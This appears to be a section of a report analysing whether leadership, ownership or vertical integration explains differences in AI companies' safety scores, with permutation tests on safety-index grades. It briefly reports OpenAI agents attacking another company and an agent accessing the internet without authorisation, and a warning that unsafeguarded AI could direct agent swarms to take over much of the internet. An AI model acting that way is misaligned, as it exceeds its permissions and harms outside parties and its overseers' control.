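The details don't support that conclusion very well. Grok's sexualised images spread in December and January, and safety staff left around that time, all before the merger. The images also can't explain much of the fall, because xAI already had an F for current harms. Its grade for safety frameworks fell by only one step, which could be due to changes in the review panel.

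The clearest change after the merger was that xAI didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey, sent on 20 April 2026, though it had answered every earlier one. SpaceX was preparing to go public, and lawyers often discourage companies from volunteering information at that stage. The merger may therefore have made xAI less open, which would explain part of the lower score even if its model testing didn't change.

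In later tests by FAR.AI, Grok 4.5 resisted requests about biological weapons better than Grok 4.3 had, but it was still the easiest flagship model to misuse overall. xAI was careless before the merger and mostly remained so afterwards. Because Elon Musk was in charge throughout, this fits the leadership explanation better than the ownership one.

### Meta under Alexandr Wang

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg kept control of Meta, so this is a fairly clear case of a change in leadership without a change in ownership.

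Wang had shown some interest in severe risks. A few months earlier, he had written a paper on superintelligence and national security with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025. He had long been its chief AI scientist and was one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI threatens humanity.

Meta's safety work had improved by June 2026. It ran more internal and outside tests, published a more detailed framework, and began paying people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. The institute's reviewers welcomed Meta's new engagement with frontier risks but still gave the company an F for existential safety.

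Part of the rise in Meta's overall score reflects greater openness. Its information-sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+, which accounts for about 0.1 of the 0.22 increase, and answering the survey counts directly towards that grade. The improvement in risk assessment is better evidence that Meta changed how it works, because running tests takes more effort than answering a questionnaire.

Other causes could explain the improvement equally well. California began to require safety frameworks and reports on new models in January 2026, so Meta would have had to publish more under any Chief AI Officer. Its models had also become more capable, which made some dangerous abilities worth testing for the first time. The index had barely changed by November 2025, five months after Wang arrived, so the improvement came closer to the new law than to his appointment. That timing doesn't rule out his influence,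 because a new executive needs time to train a model and write a policy.

Some things got worse under Wang. Meta weakened its pause commitment in April 2026, and its grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D-. He bears little responsibility for the lower grade, since the reviewers cited a jury verdict about Meta's social networks and chatbot rules that mostly predated him. He bears more responsibility for the weaker pause commitment, because the same framework gives the Chief AI Officer the final say on releases.

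Meta also cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 and laid off some of the staff who checked its products for privacy and other risks. These cuts weaken the argument that the new leadership valued caution for its own sake.

### OpenAI after the board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned five days later. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

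OpenAI ended the crisis with the same chief executive but fewer people willing to oppose him. Its first safety framework came out four weeks after his return and was stricter than its current one. The company had set up the team responsible for the framework before the crisis began, so the framework isn't evidence that the crisis made OpenAI more careful.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, left in May 2024. Jan Leike left the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They had led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded it within days. OpenAI had created the team less than a year earlier and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Fortune reported that the team never received that much.

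OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. In October 2024 it also disbanded a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The work can continue after a company disbands a separate team, but the company loses a manager whose only job is to ask for more safety research.

The best measure of what changed is how long OpenAI tested its models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but only days for some newer models. One tester said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

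Automation probably saved some time, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Altman was chief executive throughout, so a change of leader can't explain it either. The loss of people who could resist him might explain it, and so might competition, since OpenAI had few serious rivals when it tested GPT-4 and several by 2025.

OpenAI reorganised again in 2026, when it reportedly moved its safety staff under the head of research. Google did nearly the opposite, moving its risk team out of its laboratory. Critics could object to both changes. OpenAI's safety staff may see new models earlier, but they answer to a manager who also has to get those models finished. Google's team is less exposed to the pressure to finish models, but it is also further from the work on them.

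Later that year OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman still led the company, and it had no new owner. The main difference was that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and the public had found out. A serious incident therefore seems able to change a company's conduct faster than a reorganisation can, though OpenAI resumed training soon after each pause.

### What OpenAI's former staff took to Anthropic

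Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company around the end of 2020 with the other founders of Anthropic. They had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developer increases its size, training data and computing power. They brought this experience and their concern about safety to Anthropic.

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and went on to compete at the frontier.

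The two companies had similar technology, a shared history and no data centres of their own, so ownership can't explain why only one waited. The difference probably came from their founders' priorities, but waiting was also easier for Anthropic because it had no established product to protect and little to lose except a head start.

OpenAI staff continued to leave for Anthropic. Leike joined within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August 2024 to work on alignment. These moves probably widened the gap between the two companies' safety research, though neither company's ownership changed.

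Anthropic has since lost staff over complaints like those at OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a scientist, resigned in September 2026 after warning that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems that they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, criticised AI companies for "underinvesting in safety", according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Two departures from a company with thousands of employees don't prove that its culture has changed, but they suggest that founders who care about safety can't permanently protect a company from the pressures they faced at their previous employer.

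### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that companies should slow down when their safeguards can't keep up with their models' abilities. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, then agree with one another on the pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate internationally.

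Amodei had rejected similar proposals in 2023. He explained that models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyber attacks, so waiting would have taught researchers little. Current models provide much more evidence about how AI fails. Sharma reports that Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Amodei also warned that within six to 12 months, AI without enough safeguards could direct swarms of agents capable of taking over large parts of the internet.

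Amodei had been losing patience with governments for some time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His September plan relies on companies to take the first step, which doesn't require any government's approval.

*Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk replied the same day. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". In March 2023, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI in the same month, so his support for a pause hasn't always affected what he does.

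Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. But he no longer runs Gemini's development, so his support commits Google to very little.

Zuckerberg was the exception, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing to Meta's delay of a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat.

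Amodei and Altman disagreed about what the companies need from the government. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei therefore asked for an exemption. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to start improving safety.

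Both can be right, because they describe different things. OpenAI can let in evaluators or improve its monitoring on its own. Agreeing with Anthropic on when to train the next model is legally riskier, and it is also the part of Amodei's plan that would slow the industry the most.

### Executives' words and companies' lobbying

Lobbying is a useful check on these statements because it shows which rules a company will accept when those rules might become law. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The governor vetoed it after much of the industry lobbied against it. A weaker bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

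| | Chief position on slowing down, 2026 | Record on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei, Anthropic** | Slow down when safeguards fall behind | Cautiously favoured SB 1047 after amendments; endorsed SB 53; gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation |
| **Altman, OpenAI** | Agrees, and wants to start without waiting for new laws | Opposed SB 1047; its president helps fund a political group that opposes strict state AI laws; welcomes federal rules |
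| **Hassabis, Google** | Agrees, and wants a standards body | Google opposed SB 1047 |
| **Zuckerberg, Meta** | No general slowdown needed | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU's code; funds political groups that support candidates friendly to AI |
| **Musk, xAI** | Agrees, and wants competitors to review one another's models | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI sued California over a law on disclosing training data |

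Anthropic's lobbying fits its chief executive's statements best, although critics allege that it has privately tried to weaken some of the bills. Meta is also fairly consistent, since Zuckerberg doesn't call for a slowdown and his company generally resists new rules.

The gap between words and conduct is wider at OpenAI and Google. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged both companies to lobby less against state AI safety laws. Seven months later, it was still asking them to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. It found a similar gap at xAI. A company can reasonably prefer one national law to many state laws, but opposing the state laws before a national one exists means less regulation for now.

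Critics think Anthropic's support for regulation is also self-interested. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, is among those who questioned Amodei's motives for proposing a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that the two had already argued over regulation in August, when Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. SB 53 partly supports Amodei's claim, because its strictest duties apply only to large developers such as Anthropic. Still, a company already near the front can afford lawyers and testers more easily than a newcomer about to reach the same size.

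The companies' actions since September don't closely follow their leaders' replies. OpenAI began its second training pause eight days after Altman's post, but it did so because an agent had accessed the internet without authorisation. Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Musk endorsed the slowdown, but xAI isn't publicly known to have delayed anything for safety. Meta had delayed a model, although its chief executive saw no need for a general slowdown.

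## Does integration predict the scores?

Among the five companies, integrated developers score lower. On the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, average 2.47, while the integrated developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, average 1.33. The 1.14-point gap is a little more than a full letter grade. But five companies are too few to rule out chance, and most of the gap disappears if xAI is counted as independent or the comparison includes more companies.

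### What five companies can show

A permutation test measures how likely a gap this large would be if integration had nothing to do with the scores and the labels "integrated" and "independent" were assigned at random. There are ten ways to pick two independent companies from five, and only one of them picks the two highest scorers. The chance of a gap this large in this direction is therefore one in ten, a one-sided p-value of 0.1.

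A two-sided test also counts gaps at least as large in the opposite direction. It is fairer here because there were plausible arguments in advance that integration could help or hurt. This adds one grouping, in which Meta and xAI are the independent pair and trail the other three by 1.33. Two of the ten groupings now count, so the p-value is 0.2.

Researchers often look for a p-value below 0.05. A comparison of these five companies can't produce one. The two groups' scores already separate perfectly, so a wider gap wouldn't lower the p-value. Six companies split evenly could only just reach 0.05, because there are 20 ways to divide them. The five companies also aren't a random sample of a larger population, so the p-value is only a rough guide to how little their scores can prove.

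The earlier editions of the index don't solve this problem, because the institute graded the same five companies each time. The gap was 0.74 in December 2024, 1.02 in July 2025 and 1.04 in December 2025. The later editions add information about those companies but include no new ones. In the first edition, Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI, so the two groups' scores overlapped.

### Moving xAI and adding four companies

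xAI is the hardest of the five developers to classify. If it counts as independent, the gap shrinks from 1.14 to 0.20, and half of all possible groupings would produce a gap at least that large.

The Future of Life Institute also graded Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. Under the simplest labels, Alibaba is integrated and the other three are independent. In the table, a negative gap means the integrated developers score higher. The gaps use unrounded averages.

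| Companies and labels | Independent average | Integrated average | Gap | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 2.47 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Five, with xAI independent | 1.86 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Nine companies, simplest labels | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Nine, with xAI independent | 1.21 | 1.40 | −0.19 | 0.65 |
| Nine, with DeepSeek and Mistral integrated | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

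With all nine companies included and the simplest labels, integrated and independent developers score almost the same. The average rank in both groups is fifth.

Alibaba is clearly integrated, since it owns one of China's largest cloud businesses. Z.ai is a specialist AI developer and fits the independent group reasonably well. DeepSeek and Mistral are harder to classify, and either could reasonably count as partly integrated. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own computing clusters. Mistral announced its own computing business, Mistral Compute, in 2025.

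Moving both companies raises the gap to 1.00 and lowers the one-sided p-value to just under 0.05. This is a reason for caution about the method rather than a finding, because DeepSeek and Mistral have the two lowest scores and whichever group they join looks worse. A researcher who had already seen the scores could get almost any answer by choosing among defensible labels.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for all of the independent developers' lead. With the simplest labels, the other three independent developers average 0.56, less than half the integrated developers' average.

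The lower half of the ranking also changes quickly. In December 2025 xAI was fourth, followed by Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026 Meta had overtaken xAI and Z.ai, and Alibaba had climbed from last place to sixth. Meta's and Alibaba's basic structures hadn't changed in that time.

### The twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI's study of safety frameworks covers the same five companies, plus Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, G42, Naver, Magic and Cohere.

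Microsoft and Amazon are clearly integrated, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry uses. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, a South Korean search company, both have cloud businesses, so they are probably integrated too. Magic and Cohere are start-ups that sell AI to programmers and businesses.

| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Magic 11%, Cohere 8% | 21.5% |
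| Large integrated US companies | Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, xAI 16%, Nvidia 16% | 18.2% |
| Other integrated companies | G42 24%, Naver 10% | 17.0% |

The four independent developers lead the eight integrated ones as a group by 3.6 percentage points. Of the 495 ways to choose four companies from the twelve, 125 give a gap at least this large, for a one-sided p-value of 0.25.

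The spread of scores is more informative than the averages. The six large American companies scored within five points of one another, while the independent developers took the top two places and two of the bottom three. A company's score is therefore fairly predictable if it is integrated and much less so if it is independent.

One possible reason is that large companies have similar lawyers, compliance departments and customers, which might make their policies alike. Independent companies vary more in size and purpose. Cohere's framework, for example, omits the risk of AI copying itself because the company considers the research on that risk too immature.

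Among the original five, the gap also varies by part of the framework. It is 28 points for governance and 22 for treating risks, but only 1.5 for analysing and evaluating them. Google and Meta may describe some of their governance in company-wide policies, which the study didn't score. If so, part of the gap comes from where companies write down their rules.

G42's score, the third highest, involves a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they did the study, helped G42 write its framework. Excluding G42 lowers the integrated developers' average from 17.9% to 17.0%, which doesn't change the overall result.

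METR recorded which of the same twelve companies had set conditions for halting development or deployment in older versions of their frameworks. Conditions for halting development were more common among independent developers (three of four) than integrated ones (five of eight), but conditions for halting deployment were more common among integrated developers (seven of eight) than independent ones (two of four). With groups this small, which one looks more careful depends on which type of condition is compared.

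### Two scorecards on openness and promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on their promises, using what they had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%.

The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, a mix of independent and integrated companies. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Apple came last with 13%, although it is very rich and designs its own chips. Forum membership therefore predicts these scores much better than integration does, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

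The study also offers a small test of whether integrated developers are better at security. Only Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI scored above zero for protecting their models from theft, while Meta scored zero. The scores reflect what companies disclosed, so Meta could have excellent security that it keeps secret.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a separate measure of openness, gives a clearer hint that company structure matters. Amazon and Google disclosed similar kinds of information, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could have brought its disclosure habits with them.

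Among the six companies in all three editions of the index, Meta ranked first in 2023 and OpenAI second. By 2025, Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Meta was integrated throughout, so integration can't explain why its rank changed so much.

### Other explanations

Any trait that Anthropic and OpenAI share and the other three developers lack fits the five scores as well as independence does. For example, both are public benefit corporations, and both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A permutation test on headquarters location would also give a one-sided p-value of 0.1. Several more serious explanations also overlap with integration.

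Country predicts the nine scores better than integration does. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64. Only three of the 126 ways to split the nine companies into groups of five and four give a gap that large, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government regulates them differently, so some of the gap may reflect what the index counts.

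Separating the companies by country also reverses the result for integration. Among the American companies, the independent developers lead by 1.14. Among the others, Alibaba scores 0.31 higher than the average of its three independent competitors.

The effect of **open release** is hard to separate from that of country, because all four companies outside the United States release open models. It also depends on the index, as openness may lower a company's score for safety practices but raise its score for transparency. Wan and colleagues found a wide gap among open developers. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

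**Consumer reach** could lower a company's score by exposing more people to its mistakes. The three most transparent companies in Wan and colleagues' index all sell mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does. Google, Meta and xAI have large consumer products, but so does OpenAI, which outscores all three on the AI Safety Index, so reach can't be the whole explanation.

The integrated companies are nearly all very large, while the independent ones range from small start-ups to OpenAI. Cohere and Magic score badly, possibly because they have fewer people to write and carry out a safety policy. If so, a fair comparison would match companies by size, but no integrated developer is as small as Magic.

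**Founders' motives** may explain both a company's independence and its safety work.

Researchers normally separate explanations like these with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Integration and these five alternatives would require at least six estimates plus a baseline. With only five companies, many combinations of estimates would fit the scores perfectly, and integration might explain all of the differences in one combination and none in another. Nine companies would be enough for the regression, but each estimate could still depend on one or two of them.

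### Why more scorecards add little

Several scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, but they share some evidence, so their agreement strengthens the case less than it seems to. For example, SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the material behind SaferAI's own ratings, so if SaferAI misread a company's policy, the mistake could affect both scorecards. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the study of White House promises, and the study borrowed its method from the index.

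If the errors in four scorecards had a correlation of 0.8, averaging them would be about as accurate as using 1.2 scorecards with independent errors. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably well above zero because all the scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish.

Independent scorecards could measure each company more accurately, but the sample would still be only five companies. Even with perfect scores, the two-sided p-value would be 0.2 if the companies stayed in the same order and the mirror-image gap was at least as large as the observed one.

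### Can anyone score leadership and mission?

The AI Safety Index already counts factors such as a company's legal structure and whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. A researcher who rated Dario Amodei's leadership by his warnings, then compared that rating with Anthropic's score, would be counting the same warnings in both measures.

These indicators probably don't cause the gap between the two groups. They belong to the governance and information-sharing domains, and the gap is still about 1.05 when calculated from the letter grades for the other four domains. But reviewers knew which company they were grading, so a company's reputation could have influenced their judgement in every domain.

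A better measure of mission would use only facts from before the conduct it is meant to explain. One rough measure is whether any of a company's founders had publicly worried about advanced AI before starting it. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI all had such a founder, and Meta didn't. Those four average 1.90, compared with Meta's 1.32. If each of the five companies in turn were compared with the average of the other four, two would show a gap at least this large, so the one-sided p-value is 0.4. xAI doesn't fit the pattern, because Elon Musk had warned about AI for years and his company scored lowest of the five.

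Leadership is even harder to test because each company has a different leader, so leadership would fit all five scores perfectly even if it caused none of them. Researchers could ask people to rate leaders' past decisions with names and companies removed, then see whether the ratings predict later conduct. However, it would be difficult to disguise Musk or Mark Zuckerberg well enough.

### The missing study

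No published study appears to have tested statistically whether integrated AI developers behave more safely than independent ones. The closest is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks.

Among the 100 largest companies, developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, and companies that provide AI infrastructure acknowledged 4.7. Of the 13 general-purpose developers, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The averages don't compare independent developers with integrated ones, because a company can belong to both categories. They also don't measure whether companies manage the risks they acknowledge.

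Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare the developers that also provide infrastructure with those that don't. But the sample dates from December 2025 and covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. An updated sample could include Anthropic, which is now listed, but not yet OpenAI.
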